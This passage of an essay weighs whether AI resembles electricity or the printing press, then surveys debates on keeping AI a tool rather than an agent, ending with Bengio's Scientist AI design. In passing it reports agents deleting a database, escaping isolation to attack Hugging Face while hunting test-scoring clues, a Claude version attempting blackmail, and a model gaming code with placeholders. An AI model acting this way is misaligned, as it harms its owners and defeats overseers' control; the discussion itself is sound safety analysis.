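A British plug shows how one of these protections works. It contains a fuse rated at up to 13 amps, and British homes receive electricity at about 230 volts. Power is voltage multiplied by current:

230 volts × 13 amps = 2,990 watts

This is enough for a kettle. If a fault makes the appliance draw far more current, a thin wire in the fuse melts and breaks the circuit. (A real fuse isn't exact, and it will carry somewhat more than its rating for a while.)

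The fuse protects the cable because it limits the current, and the danger grows with the current. The heat produced in a cable rises with the square of the current, so a cable with a resistance of 0.1 ohms gives off about 17 watts at 13 amps and about 68 watts at 26 amps. An engineer can calculate the current at which the insulation would burn and choose a fuse that melts first. It doesn't matter what the appliance is for or what its owner intends to do with it.

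People who run AI agents can set similar limits, stopping an agent after a fixed number of steps or once it has used a given amount of computing or money. These limits help contain harm that grows with activity, such as the harm from an agent sending thousands of emails.

But an agent's most harmful action may cost very little. The command that deleted PocketOS's database took nine seconds, and no sensible spending limit would have stopped it. A larger budget may make a job safer if the agent spends it on tests and second opinions, as the agents that rewrote Bun did.

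Electrical engineers ran into a similar problem. A current of about 0.03 amps through the chest can be dangerous, but a 13 amp fuse allows more than 400 times as much, so a shock can kill a person without blowing the fuse. To prevent this, engineers had to build a different device, which compares the current flowing out along one wire with the current returning along the other. If less current returns, some may be passing through a person, and the device cuts the power within a fraction of a second.

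The lesson for AI is to look for the quantity that tracks the harm. Approval for deletions, narrower permissions and delayed erasure resemble the second electrical device more than the fuse. They are also harder to design, because the same command can be what the owner wants one day and disastrous the next, and no instrument measures the difference.

### Current does not look for another way

An electric current has no aims and makes no choices. When a switch opens, the current stops, and it can't plan to restart when no one is watching or persuade someone to close the switch. This is why a design that has passed its tests can protect millions of homes for decades.

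Whether or not it has a will, an AI agent may try something else when it meets a barrier, as OpenAI's supposedly isolated agents did. A safeguard that worked against one model may fail against the next, which may find more ways around it.

Safety is still possible despite this difference. Banks mostly succeed in protecting money from ingenious thieves, but they have to keep changing their defenses because thieves change their methods. Computer security is a better precedent than house wiring for making agents safe, though a less comforting one, because nobody expects the work to be finished.

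AI systems now write much of the software used to build their successors. Electricity helped engineers improve electrical equipment by lighting their workshops and running their tools, but the engineers produced the designs. In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic (2026) said that its model Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code the company accepted in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. In September the company reported that Claude had led 26 percent of its AI research and development work in August, compared with less than 1 percent in February. People still supervised that work, and the percentages for work led by Claude were based on ratings by Anthropic's own models.

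Those figures do not mean that Anthropic is moving five times as fast, because writing code is only part of research. If it takes 40 percent of a project's time and AI reduces that to nothing, the project finishes about 1.7 times as fast. Researchers still have to decide what to try, wait for computers to run the experiments and work out what the results mean. Anthropic has found no sustained doubling of its pace of progress. Mills in the 1890s that bought an electric motor but kept their old shafts saw limited gains for a similar reason, since they had changed only one part of the process.

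Computers have also helped engineers design better computers for decades, and people stayed in charge throughout. This is a good precedent for Narayanan and Kapoor, and a better one than electricity, because computers contributed to their own improvement. It is less clear how long the precedent will hold. Chip design programs did not take over directing research, but if Anthropic's ratings are right, the share of work that Claude led at the company grew from almost nothing to a quarter in six months.

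*Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* proposes that AI would depart from the pattern of electricity and computing if AI systems materially improved their own training, evaluation or deployment without human oversight. By that test, Anthropic's figures do not yet show a break, because people oversee the work. But oversight can become a formality, as when someone approves changes faster than anyone could read them. The test therefore depends on how much the supervisors at Anthropic really check, which the share of code that Claude writes doesn't measure.

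## The printing press and the claim that upheaval leads to progress

Electricity doesn't convey opinions, so we can't learn much from its history about a machine that produces words. People usually compare such a machine to the printing press, which Johannes Gutenberg introduced to Europe in the German city of Mainz around 1450.

The comparison is appealing partly because the press had enemies who now look foolish. In the early 1470s Filippo de Strata, a monk on the Venetian island of Murano, appealed to the Doge against the printers. He complained that they were flooding the market with cheap erotic writing, and that young girls were learning sin from the Roman poet Ovid. The Doge ignored him, according to Transformer's *History suggests the AI backlash will fail*.

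People who cite such cases usually argue as follows:

1. Printing alarmed rulers, priests and scribes.
2. They could not stop it.
3. It brought knowledge to far more people, and almost nobody now regrets it.
4. AI alarms people in much the same way, so their alarm will look just as mistaken.

Several opponents of printing were right about what it would do, even though they failed to stop it. De Strata, a monk and scribe, warned that printers would ruin people who made books by hand. *Gutenberg's message to the AI era* (Brookings, 2024), by Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the US Federal Communications Commission, quotes the sixteenth-century Vicar of Croydon: "We must root out printing or printing will root us out." The Catholic Church did lose England. Most people today prefer the world that followed, but that judgment about which side deserved to win doesn't show that the opponents were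 wrong about printing's effects.

A mistaken warning about one technology does not show that warnings about later ones are also mistaken. A reader of the Transformer article replied that Plato was wrong about writing, but that critics of social media algorithms were essentially right.

### The press and the bomb

Senator Josh Hawley made the comparison at the US Senate hearing of May 2023 where Sam Altman called GPT-4 a tool. According to the official record, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2024), Hawley asked in his opening statement whether AI would be like the printing press or the atom bomb. He said the printing press had spread knowledge and power to ordinary people and led to greater liberty, while the atom bomb was a huge breakthrough whose terrible consequences "continue to haunt us to this day". Hawley said he didn't know which AI would be, because the answer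 "has not yet been written", and that it was partly up to Congress to write it.

Altman chose the printing press as his comparison a few minutes later. "We think it can be a printing press moment," he said. "We have to work together to make it so." His hope was conditional, but people who use the comparison to reassure others tend to leave out the second sentence.

In the same statement, Altman suggested that the government might require licenses and tests for the most capable models. This fits badly with the comparison to the printing press, because governments once licensed printers too, and most people now regard that as censorship. Licensing AI models is easier to defend if they can do damage that books can't, but that would be a reason to think AI differs from the press in the most important respect.

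Hawley's choice was too simple as well, since the press also spread hatred and nuclear physics also produced medical treatments and electricity. But he used both precedents to say that the outcome was open, and most speakers who cite either one don't say this.

### LeCun and the Ottoman ban

Yann LeCun, who was Meta's chief AI scientist before he founded his own company, has for years cited the printing press to argue against restricting AI. In March 2024, he said on the Lex Fridman Podcast (*Transcript for Yann Lecun*) that AI would make humanity smarter, as the press had done by making books cheap enough that many more people had a reason to learn to read. He credited the press with the Enlightenment, democracy and science.

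LeCun then compared Europe with the Ottoman Empire, which he said had banned printing in Arabic for 200 years. He had assumed the rulers wanted to protect religious dogma, but Omar Al Olama, the minister for AI in the United Arab Emirates, told him they were protecting the calligraphers, a powerful body of scribes. LeCun asked who today wants AI regulated to protect their jobs.

Al Olama tells the story in Fortune (2023). In his version, the calligraphers went to Sultan Selim I, and the empire turned against the press in 1515. "We overregulated a technology," he said.

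If one civilization accepted the press, a neighboring one banned it, and the first then pulled ahead, comparing the two would give us better evidence than a single success story and teach us something about the harm a ban does. So it matters a good deal whether the ban existed.

Ottoman sultans probably didn't ban printing, at least not in the way usually claimed. In *Did Ottoman Sultans Ban Print?* (2017), the historian Kathryn Schwartz traces the belief that two sultans banned it to a rumor in early modern Europe. Ottomans adopted the belief in the nineteenth century, and historians made it standard in the twentieth. In a passage quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Did Ottoman Sultans ban print?* (2023), she argues that the surviving sources do not support the ban, and that European scholars used it to explain what they saw as Ottoman inadequacy.

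An early European report shows how the rumor of an Ottoman ban on printing could start. Pearse (2009) quotes it in *Printing banned by Islam?*. According to the report, the Ottomans could not yet be persuaded to print because they thought their scriptures would no longer be scriptures if printed. The report also says they refused public clocks because clocks would weaken the authority of the men who call the faithful to prayer. It describes reluctance but mentions no decree. Pearse also reports that the historian John-Paul Ghobrial suggested another early reference concerns a narrower rule, against non-Muslims printing in the language of the ruling Muslims, though Pearse isn't sure that Ghobrial is right.

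The delay was real. Schwartz, in *Book history, print, and the Middle East*, says that printing became commonplace in Europe from the early sixteenth century but took off in the Middle East only in the nineteenth. The history in between weakens LeCun's argument. In 1727 Sultan Ahmed III authorized a press in Istanbul, run by İbrahim Müteferrika. Ayalon, in *The Arabic Print Revolution*, says the sultan's decree listed as many as ten benefits of printing and predicted that books would become numerous. If a ban had been the main obstacle, printing should have boomed once the sultan gave permission. But the press ran only at intervals after Müteferrika died in 1747, and Ayalon dates the real beginning of printing in the Turkish- and Arabic-speaking parts of the empire to the following century.

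The empire's chief religious authority limited the permission by excluding books on Islamic law, theology, the interpretation of the Quran and the sayings of the Prophet, which must have removed many of the titles educated readers wanted. *Reconsidering the Role of Ulema and Scribal Actors in the Ottoman Transition* (Başaran, 2023) reports that the same ruling appointed three religious scholars to check the printed books for mistakes and a fourth to oversee the proofreading. Senior judges later revived the press when it lapsed.

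Başaran shows that calligraphers also helped, by shaping the look of printed books so that readers used to manuscripts would accept them. The tension she finds came from local people who wanted a bigger part in the press and resented the foreigners it employed. Most of her evidence concerns the early nineteenth century, so it doesn't show what calligraphers wanted in 1515. But it doesn't support the story that a guild opposed the press, and no one in this debate has produced a document in which the calligraphers ask for a ban.

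Europe also restricted the press. In 1515, the year of the supposed Ottoman ban, Pope Leo X forbade the publication of any book without the Church's approval, as Wheeler writes for Brookings. English governments licensed printing for much of the next two centuries. Europe still had its Enlightenment, so this history doesn't simply show that regulated technologies wither. The Ottoman case looks more like the factories that kept their old shafts after electricity arrived, since a society with a working system of handwritten books had less reason to adopt print quickly. Schwartz would be wary even of this comparison, because asking why the Ottomans did not print assumes that print transforms every society it reaches.

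### What printing changed in Europe

The historian Elizabeth Eisenstein's *The Printing Press as an Agent of Change* (1979) is the classic account of print as a revolution. Scribes introduced errors whenever they copied a book, so texts tended to get worse over time. Printing gave scholars in distant cities the same text, table or map. They could compare notes, report mistakes to the printer and expect a better edition, so knowledge could accumulate. According to Wheeler, within half a century of Gutenberg's first press, every major European city had printers, and they had produced more books than scribes had in the previous thousand years.

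Adrian Johns, another historian, objected in *The Nature of the Book* (1998) that early printed books were much less dependable than that. Printers pirated one another's work and made careless mistakes, and readers could not be sure that the author named on the title page had written or approved the text. Johns argued that printers, booksellers and scholars had to build the trust that people now place in print, through trade rules, personal reputation and scientific societies.

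The journalism professor Jeff Jarvis says in the World Economic Forum's *The Gutenberg Parenthesis* that people did not trust print at first because anybody could print a pamphlet and nobody could tell where it came from. They put more faith in people they knew. Başaran notes that many historians now prefer to describe the change as a long transformation, partly because books printed before 1501 looked much like manuscripts and took much the same work to prepare.

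Eisenstein and Johns can both be partly right. The press made it possible to produce a thousand identical maps, which even the most careful scribes could not do, but it could not make printers honest. The disagreement still matters for AI. If the benefits of print came mainly from the press itself, we might expect similar benefits from another machine that spreads knowledge. If they came largely from people who spent generations making print reliable, the precedent supports expecting such benefits from AI only if somebody does similar work again.

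The economist Jeremiah Dittmar compared European cities that had a printing press by 1500 with similar cities that did not, and found that those with presses grew faster over the following century. Another economist, Jared Rubin, found that cities with a press by 1500 were also more likely to become Protestant.

Printers may have chosen lively cities that would have grown or changed religion anyway. To account for this, both economists used distance from Mainz. Early printers learned the trade there and then spread outward, so a city close to Mainz was more likely to get a press early, for reasons that had little to do with its own prospects. The method works only if being near Mainz did not help in some other way, such as through trade along the Rhine. Even if it works, population growth doesn't measure whether people in those cities lived better.

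The same presses also spread ideas that led to killing. In the 1480s printers began to issue the *Malleus Maleficarum*, a handbook for finding and prosecuting witches. The sociologist Kerice Doten-Snitker and her colleagues compared the dates of its editions with those of witch trials across Central Europe, and found that cities became more likely to hold trials after new editions appeared and after neighboring cities began holding them. Such a study can't show what any particular judge had read. But the finding fits with what the press did for astronomy and for Martin Luther, which was to make ideas cheap to spread whether or not they were true.

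New Savanna's *Stop it! The printing press did not create the Enlightenment* (2023) makes a more basic objection, that a press can spread thought but can't create it. The post gives more credit to calculation with Arabic numerals, which reached Europe in the early thirteenth century. Anyone who follows the procedure correctly gets the same answer, which may have taught people to expect that others could check scientific claims too. That theory is speculative, but the objection behind it is sound. LeCun may be right that there would have been no Enlightenment without the press, but that would make the press only one of several necessary ingredients. Printers in China and Korea used movable type well before Gutenberg, and no European-style Enlightenment followed there.

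### The people who lived through it

LeCun acknowledged to Fridman that the printing press also created 200 years of religious conflict, because people who read the Bible for themselves found that they disagreed with their priests. But he doubted that anyone today would call its overall effect negative. The economist Tyler Cowen reasoned similarly in a 2023 post about AI, which New Savanna quotes. He mentioned the Wars of Religion and the writings of Lenin, Hitler and Mao, then concluded that anyone redoing world history "would take the printing press in a heartbeat."

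Cowen and LeCun are at least consistent, unlike speakers who cite only the Enlightenment. Someone who credits the press with the Enlightenment, which came more than two centuries later, has to count the wars too, because they came sooner and their causal link to the press is no weaker.

Cowen is probably right about what people would choose today, but we get the books and the science without living through the wars. The Thirty Years' War alone killed millions, many of them peasants who had never owned a book. They suffered much of the harm and saw little of the benefit, so it is odd to settle the question by asking people born centuries later.

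The benefits came slowly, even for readers. Jarvis points out that the essay, the modern novel, the newspaper and a market for printed plays appeared only around 1600, about 150 years after Gutenberg.

The industrial revolution followed a similar pattern more quickly. Transformer describes "Engels' Pause", the three decades or so before the 1840s when British productivity and profits rose but wages and living standards did not. When skilled textile workers known as Luddites smashed the new machines, the government sent about 12,000 soldiers and made machine breaking punishable by death. A stocking maker who lost his trade in 1812 at the age of 30 would have been nearly 60 when the pause ended, so industry could have ruined him even though it made Britain richer.

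A society can retrain or compensate the people a new technology harms first, or spread the change over more years, and still get the large benefit to later generations. The history of print is therefore a poor argument against such measures, even if everything good LeCun says about print is true.

People who cite the printing press as a precedent also assume that society will recover. The religious wars ended, the survivors rebuilt their towns, and printing continued. But people can look back only on upheavals that somebody survived, so the history of the press can't show whether Altman was right to fear that AI could end humanity.

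### What rules can reach

Wheeler draws a more careful lesson than LeCun. He thinks nobody could contain Gutenberg's design because it was what we would now call open source, so others could copy and improve it. Pope Leo X could not control the presses, so he tried to control what they printed. Wheeler calls the pope's order "ham-handed" but agrees that the output was the right target, and he would regulate the effects of AI instead of the technology.

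He sorts those effects into three groups. Old abuses that AI makes easier, such as scams and discrimination, already have laws against them. Problems that came with digital platforms, such as the loss of privacy, need new rules, which he says Europe and Britain have begun to write but the United States has not. For effects that nobody can yet name, he wants new expert agencies that can move quickly. He also warns that new technology "produces upheaval long before it permits stability".

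His claim that nobody can control the technology itself holds for some models. When a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone with suitable computers can copy it, and no authority can collect the copies. But training a leading model takes an enormous data center that only a few companies and governments can afford, whereas a few skilled craftsmen could build a press in a workshop. Regulators therefore have a point of control that Leo X lacked, at least until the weights are leaked or published.

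The history of English print suggests that who writes the rules matters as much as whether there are any. McGill University's *What the history of the printing press can teach us about AI* (2025) summarizes research on early modern press regulation by Ali Ekber Cinar, a doctoral candidate in law. He found that people needed both money and a direct connection to the technology to influence the rules, and that a broad range of participants was essential to prevent censorship and monopoly. These findings are a reason to be wary of AI companies helping to draft their own regulations, and LeCun could endorse that concern.

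Jarvis is more doubtful about regulation. He says that history does not repeat itself, and he wants historians, anthropologists and other humanists to help judge AI. But when he asks whether people can control it, he adds, "Well, why do you want to? To what end?" He thinks the danger lies in what people do with the technology. That was a fair description of print, since every harmful pamphlet had an author who wanted it read. It doesn't fit the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, because nobody at OpenAI wanted the attack.

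### A thousand copies and a thousand answers

At the VivaTech fair in Paris in June 2026, LeCun argued that language models are the same kind of technology as the printing press because they spread knowledge and do not generate it. French Tech Journal's *LLM-pilled* reports that he called anyone who would block the models as dangerous a "medieval obscurantist".

Several people work on a printed pamphlet before it reaches the public. An author writes it, a compositor sets the type letter by letter, and somebody compares a proof with the manuscript. The press then makes a thousand copies, all with essentially the same words. A careful printer who finds something false, illegal or dangerous can refuse the job.

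Unlike a printing press, which makes many copies of one text, a language model writes a new text for each question. If a thousand people each ask it a question, it produces a thousand texts that nobody could have read beforehand. Suppose each is 2,000 words long and takes about ten minutes to read. Checking a pamphlet of that length takes ten minutes, however many copies the printer makes, but checking all the model's answers would take about 167 hours, which is more than four full working weeks. The developer can read samples or have another program screen the answers, but a sample can miss the one answer that does harm, and the program can make mistakes.

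Printing errors are also easier to trace than a model's errors. In 1631 the king's printers in London left out a "not" and produced a Bible with the commandment "Thou shalt commit adultery." Once someone noticed, the authorities knew which edition to look for and whom to fine. When a model gives one user a bad answer, other users may have received a good one, so a correction published for everybody will be irrelevant to most of them.

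The comparison fits much better when the user reads the result before doing anything with it. Someone who asks a chatbot for a letter, corrects it and signs it has taken on the author's job of approving the words. LeCun mostly has this kind of use in mind, an assistant that answers its owner's questions. The comparison fits worst when a company lets a program post the text, or run it as code, before anyone has read it.

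Yuval Noah Harari rejects the comparison altogether. In London on October 5, 2026, the journalist Maria Ressa told him that people often compare AI to earlier technologies, and he replied that they usually do so to play down its importance or its danger. According to The Nerve's *Yuval Noah Harari on the threat of AI* (2026), he said that AI is unlike both the atom bomb and the printing press, Hawley's two options, because "AIs are agents, not tools." People decide whether to use nuclear energy to light cities or destroy them, and by the same reasoning, people decide what a press prints.

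That is true of presses, but Harari claims more about AI than he needs to when he uses the word "decide", as he did in his knife comparison. He needs only the weaker claim that a model produces words that neither its developer nor its user selected, whereas a press prints only what a printer has set. That claim holds whether or not anything inside the model deserves to be called a decision.

LeCun himself has qualified the claim that models only pass knowledge on. *On the importance of Open Source AI* (Belshaw, 2026) includes a transcript of LeCun's keynote at a United Nations event that year. He said that language models are good at storing facts and repeating them at the right moment, but are not very smart. He made exceptions for coding and mathematics, where "they can invent new things a little bit", because a program can check whether the result is correct. Coding is a large exception,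 because agents write code to act on other computers. What a model invents in code can therefore have effects without a person reading it.

His best argument in that speech makes a different comparison, between AI assistants and newspapers. People increasingly get their information through AI assistants, and a handful of American and Chinese companies make most of them. Every such system is biased, he said, so a society needs many different assistants for the same reason it needs many different newspapers. He wants countries to train an open model together, each keeping its own data, and then adapt it to their own languages and values. One can accept this serious point about power and still doubt that AI will turn out as well as print did.

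LeCun's use of the comparison that June is harder to accept. The US government was preventing foreigners from using Anthropic's Fable and Mythos 5 models. In TechCentral.ie's *LeCun blasts Fable and Mythos bans* (2026), he likens this to banning the press in order to keep people stupid, and says, "Safety yes, blocking the spread of knowledge no." Safety and the spread of knowledge are fairly easy to separate with a book. A manual on computer security can explain a flaw, but someone still has to exploit it. Mythos 5 can explain a flaw and exploit it, and a month later it was responsible for most of the unsanctioned actions in the UK institute's tests. Limiting such a model therefore restricts more than access to knowledge, though this doesn't show that the American restriction was wise, since a foreigner is no more likely than an American to lose control of an agent.

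### Models as stored culture

One can defend the comparison better by first conceding that print alone is too simple a precedent. In 2025 the political scientist Henry Farrell, the psychologist Alison Gopnik, the statistician Cosma Shalizi and the sociologist James Evans argued in *Science* that the debate about intelligent machines has the wrong subject. Their article, *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, classes large models with writing, print and libraries, which let people use what other people have learned, and with markets and bureaucracies, which reorganize information as well as passing it on.

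A market price is their clearest example. When the price of bread rises, a buyer can buy less without knowing anything about the harvest. The price compresses thousands of facts about farms, mills and bakeries into one number and loses most of the detail. A language model does something similar with text. Someone who asks it for help with a job application in effect draws on thousands of earlier applicants, millions of other letter writers, and the workers who rated the model's answers.

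A comparison with market prices answers part of the objection that a model's texts have no author. The texts have many authors, just as a price has many causes. Nobody approved the particular text, but that is also true of prices, and people have learned to live with markets, partly by building institutions to limit the damage when markets fail.

Farrell and colleagues say that thinking of models as cultural technologies increases their potential impact "rather than decreases" it, because print, markets and bureaucracies transformed whole societies, for good and ill. They say earlier fears about misinformation were justified, and add that people had to work hard to establish editing, peer review and libel law and to keep revising them. They also worry that a few owners of large models could take most of the gains at the expense of the people whose writing the models depend on.

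They do reject the fear of a superintelligent being with its own goals. In 2025 they wrote that language models are no more like intelligent agents than library card catalogs are, though they allowed that some future system might be different. In *AI as Social Technology*, published in May 2026, Farrell and Shalizi still called it a category error to see large models as "self-motivated agents in the making".

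By then people were running those models as agents that send commands to other computers, which a card catalog does not do. Shalizi and Farrell took up this problem in *AI agents are self-enacting storybooks of human culture*, an essay for *The Economist* in October 2026 that they later republished on their newsletter. They build their answer from two old books. Jacques Barzun had distinguished living human intelligence from intellect, the knowledge that people have fixed in writing and stored. A mathematician, for example, can combine insights that others have left in different parts of the store instead of starting from nothing.

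The other book is Albert Lord's study of epic poetry. In the 1930s Lord and his mentor Milman Parry recorded illiterate singers in Yugoslavia who could perform for hours or days. The singers put each performance together from stock characters, phrases and situations rather than memorizing thousands of lines, so no two performances were the same. Lord argued that the *Iliad* and the *Odyssey* began this way, and that the texts we have are single versions of songs that once varied.

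In Shalizi and Farrell's account, a language model compresses the whole written record into statistical patterns and then performs from them, as the singers did. An agent also works the results of its commands into the next part of the story. This is how agents combine ideas from distant parts of mathematics and test them in Lean, and how they string together ways of breaking into a website. Shalizi and Farrell quote the mathematician Nestor Guillen, who describes the agents that OpenAI used on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the motion of fluids, as "wrappers" around the mathematics that people had already accumulated.

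Shalizi and Farrell suggest that all this may be "weirdly comforting" to ordinary people, because the agents are not gods and their abilities come from what humans have written. But the essay uses the same idea to explain how agents go wrong. A model trained to be a helpful assistant is playing a part, and it has also learned from stories about villains, so it can slip from one role into another without warning. When a version of Claude tried to blackmail people, Anthropic traced the behavior to internet text that portrays AI as evil and bent on its own survival. During the Hugging Face attack, one agent resumed work after another posted "GO", and wrote in its reasoning, "Wow crucial. GO authorisation arrived!" Shalizi and Farrell think the message had moved it onto a different storyline.

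One advantage of this explanation is that developers can test it. If stories about evil machines cause blackmail, then training a model on fewer of them, or on better stories, should make blackmail rarer. But the explanation doesn't cover every incident. The agent at PocketOS that deleted a database seems to have guessed wrong about a credential, which can be explained without such stories. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were looking for clues about how a test was scored. That aim may come more from reinforcement learning, which rewards models for high scores, than from stories.

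Some of the reassurance still holds. Someone who accepts the account doesn't need to imagine a new kind of mind with its own ambitions. They can look for the source of an agent's behavior in its training and in the text it has just received, both of which people can examine and change.

But Shalizi and Farrell's description of agents also moves the comparison from the press to the singer, and so loses the two features that made print manageable. A printed book stays as it was when the printer approved it, and it does nothing until a reader acts on it. The singer's song changes with each performance, and an agent's story affects real computers while the agent is still making it up.

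The institutions that grew up around print depended on the delay between writing and publication and on text that stayed fixed once published. Editors work during that delay, and libel courts can examine the fixed text. The closest equivalent to an editor for an AI agent is a check in the harness before each action. A publisher can hold back a doubtful book for a month while lawyers read it, but an agent that waited a month over each doubtful command would be useless to most of its paying users.

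## Whether AI can be kept a tool by design

People can aim to make AI a tool, whether or not today's systems are tools. Engineers can try to build systems that give advice and leave people to act on it, and lawmakers can try to require such systems.

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, made an influential proposal of this kind in May 2012. He was assessing the Singularity Institute, a small organization that wanted to make sure any AI more intelligent than people would be "friendly" to them. In *Thoughts on the singularity institute (SI)*, Karnofsky (2012) objected that the institute assumed such an AI would be an agent.

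### A route planner that does not drive

Karnofsky's example was Google Maps. It scores possible routes by such things as distance and likely traffic, then displays the best one. A driver who dislikes the route can change the settings or ignore the advice, and the program has no reason to trick anyone into following it. *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2*, which reprints this part of his post, gives the difference between a tool and an agent as two sets of instructions:

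- **Tool:** calculate which action would score best on a chosen measure, then summarize the calculation for the user, including the action's likely effects and the alternatives.
- **Agent:** calculate which action would score best on a chosen measure, then carry it out.

A tool and an agent do the same calculation. Karnofsky concluded that a programmer who could build an agent could usually have the program display its result instead of acting on it. He thought this would work even for AI that surpassed people, and that researchers could then use such a "Tool AI" to study how to make agents safe.

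The design of today's agents supports Karnofsky on this point, since the harness is separate from the model. But a programmer can just as easily add the execution back. In the comments on *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, a system administrator described routinely writing a program that answers a question, waiting until it does so reliably, and then letting it act with as little human input as possible. Karnofsky suggested that a tool might eventually skip some steps of human review when collecting data, once those steps had proved to work. Enough changes of this kind turn a tool into an agent, even though each may be sensible.

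Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the institute, answered in *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* that "show me a plan" is easy to say in English but hard to specify in a program. The program needs a standard for choosing an explanation as well as a plan. If the standard is how well things turn out, the best explanation may be a falsehood that gets the user to do the right thing. Developers haven't had to write such a standard for today's chatbots, but they train them on people's ratings of their answers, which can reward flattery over accuracy.

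Yudkowsky also pointed out that the most valuable answers may be ones that people can't check. If a program recommends a DNA sequence and predicts that the resulting protein will cure cancer, no one can confirm by reading the sequence that the protein will fold as predicted. A driver can see that a route leads into a lake, but a person who approves a plan without understanding it does little to catch its errors.

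Yudkowsky also disputed Karnofsky's picture of ordinary software. Computers don't ask permission before they reallocate memory, and cars adjust their fuel mixture without consulting the driver. He argued that people overestimate how much software asks for approval because they notice only the software that does. He did not completely deny that a tool might be safer, but he thought designing one correctly would not be much easier than designing a safe agent.

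In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom raised further objections, which Gwern Branwen summarizes in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*. An AI that only answers questions might steer its users towards easy questions. It might also make its forecasts come true, for example by predicting that a bank will fail and so starting the run that ruins it. Even an honest system could help an owner with bad intentions.

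Bostrom's specific objection to Tool AI is that a program searching widely enough for plans will find some that meet the request in ways nobody wanted. The model that filled Bun's code with empty placeholders did this on a small scale. A person could read that code and reject it, but might not see what was wrong with a plan to reorganize a national power grid.

### Why buyers want agents

Branwen, an independent writer, argues that tools tend to become agents, partly for economic reasons. People who ask for directions want to be at their destination, preferably without driving, so an agent that gets them there is worth more than advice.

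Requiring a person to approve each step also slows the work. Suppose software takes one minute to prepare a payment and an employee takes four minutes to approve it. Even if the software took no time at all, the total would only fall from five minutes to four, while removing the approval would cut it to one. As the software gets faster, approval accounts for a larger share of the delay, and the temptation to skip it grows.

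High-frequency trading firms buy and sell stocks within fractions of a second, too fast for anyone to approve each order. In August 2012, three months after Karnofsky's post, faulty software at Knight Capital lost the firm more than $400 million in under an hour. Branwen finds this unsurprising, because a firm that involved many people in its trading decisions could not have competed.

The products companies have sold since 2025 mostly support the economic argument, at least in programming. Jarred Sumner could not have rewritten Bun in 11 days if he had approved every line. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, an online supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, says that AI companies are trying to make their models more agentic because it makes business sense and their users want it. But we can't tell from what companies sell how many customers let agents act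 without approval, and customers who read every change before accepting it are still using something close to Tool AI.

Branwen's other reason is that acting can make a system more intelligent. An agent can choose which data to study, how long to work on a problem, which program to run and which experiment would teach it most. Branwen adds a short proof that an agent should never do worse than a tool, because it can just answer the question whenever acting wouldn't help. The proof holds only if the agent has learned when not to act, and the agent that deleted PocketOS's database had not learned this.

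Recent models give this argument some support, since they owe much of their progress in coding and mathematics to reinforcement learning. However, Branwen uses "action" broadly. His examples include concentrating on one part of an image and adjusting the size of a training step, neither of which requires a password or affects anything outside the computer. A developer can therefore get much of the benefit during training and still sell a product that only advises. Language models also learned a great deal by predicting text that people had already written.

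An AI system can also learn from actions that someone else performs. *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (Zitnik, 2026) describes AI that continuously reviews its hypotheses against new laboratory results while scientists choose which experiments to pursue. The system needs those results to improve, but it doesn't need to control the laboratory. It will also improve more slowly than AI does in mathematics, where checking a proposed solution often takes almost no time or money, because each biomedical test is slow and expensive and settles only part of the question.

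*Tools want to become agents* suggests a more direct way for a tool to become an agent. An owner asks a planning tool for the best plan that uses the available resources, which include the AI itself. The best plan may then be to let the AI run things. The owner can refuse, but refusing gets harder after a year of profitable advice, especially if a competitor has already put its own AI in charge.

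### Bounded services and human decisions

In 2019 the engineer Eric Drexler described advanced AI as a large collection of services that each do a limited job with limited resources. One service might translate a document, another might design a circuit, and a third might test the design. Even the development of new AI could be divided up this way. Society could then automate a vast range of work without building a single agent that pursued its own plans across all of it.

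Drexler did not claim that nobody would build agents. *Unfortunately, I think that tool AIs want to become agents* quotes him as saying that he assumes, rather than disputes, the importance of concerns about agents. The post itself warns that people could use the same methods and components to build dangerous agents.

The AI products of 2026 only partly fit Drexler's picture. Companies now sell one general model for translation, programming and many other tasks, and its limits usually come from the software around it. A hospital can restrict such a model to summarizing records, but the model may still contain the knowledge needed to break into a computer. A program trained only to read scans would lack that knowledge, so a mistake in its permissions would matter less.

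People are also more likely to keep the final decision in some markets than in others. Branwen mentions software that picks out promising drugs, after which doctors run the trials and decide what to give patients. The arithmetic favors removing people from payments, but here it favors keeping them. If a trial takes three years and the final decision takes a week, removing the people who decide would save less than 1 percent of the time, and would also remove those who might notice that the drug was harming patients. Branwen concedes that regulation and the fear of rare disasters may slow or even stop the adoption of agents, though he expects the pressure to continue.

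### Bengio's Scientist AI

Karnofsky wanted to keep a system from acting, and the computer scientist and Turing Award winner Yoshua Bengio also wants to keep it from acquiring aims. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposed a "Scientist AI" that would develop theories to explain what it observes and use them to answer questions, giving a probability for each answer. Bengio and his colleagues hoped it would help human scientists, check the actions of AI agents, and assist research on even more capable AI.

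Like Chai and Railton, Bengio and colleagues treat agency as a matter of degree. They say it depends on a system's intelligence, on how far it pursues goals, and on its "affordances", meaning the actions open to it. A person with locked-in syndrome, who is conscious but almost completely paralyzed, may be highly intelligent and have practically no affordances. Bengio and colleagues would still worry about a highly intelligent machine with so few affordances, because a system that can only talk to people can influence them.

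Bengio founded the non-profit LawZero in June 2025 to build the system, with $40 million from philanthropists, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) contrasts a scientist, who tries to understand the world, with an agent, which tries to change it to get what it wants. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, set out the design in detail:

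1. Software labels the training material. If an author wrote that a medicine works, the record says that the author made this claim. Plain statements of fact are reserved for such things as measurements and proofs, and for hypotheses whose truth the system has to estimate. An ambitious politician's diary thus becomes evidence about the politician, and the system has no reason to copy the ambition.
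2. A program called the Predictor learns to estimate how likely any statement is, given those records. Its training never rewards it for what happens after it gives an answer. A Predictor that started a bank run and so proved itself right would gain nothing.
3. Separate code, which people can inspect, handles any actions. Before it acts or releases an answer, it asks the Predictor how much this would raise the chance of a specified harm, and it withholds anything above a set limit.

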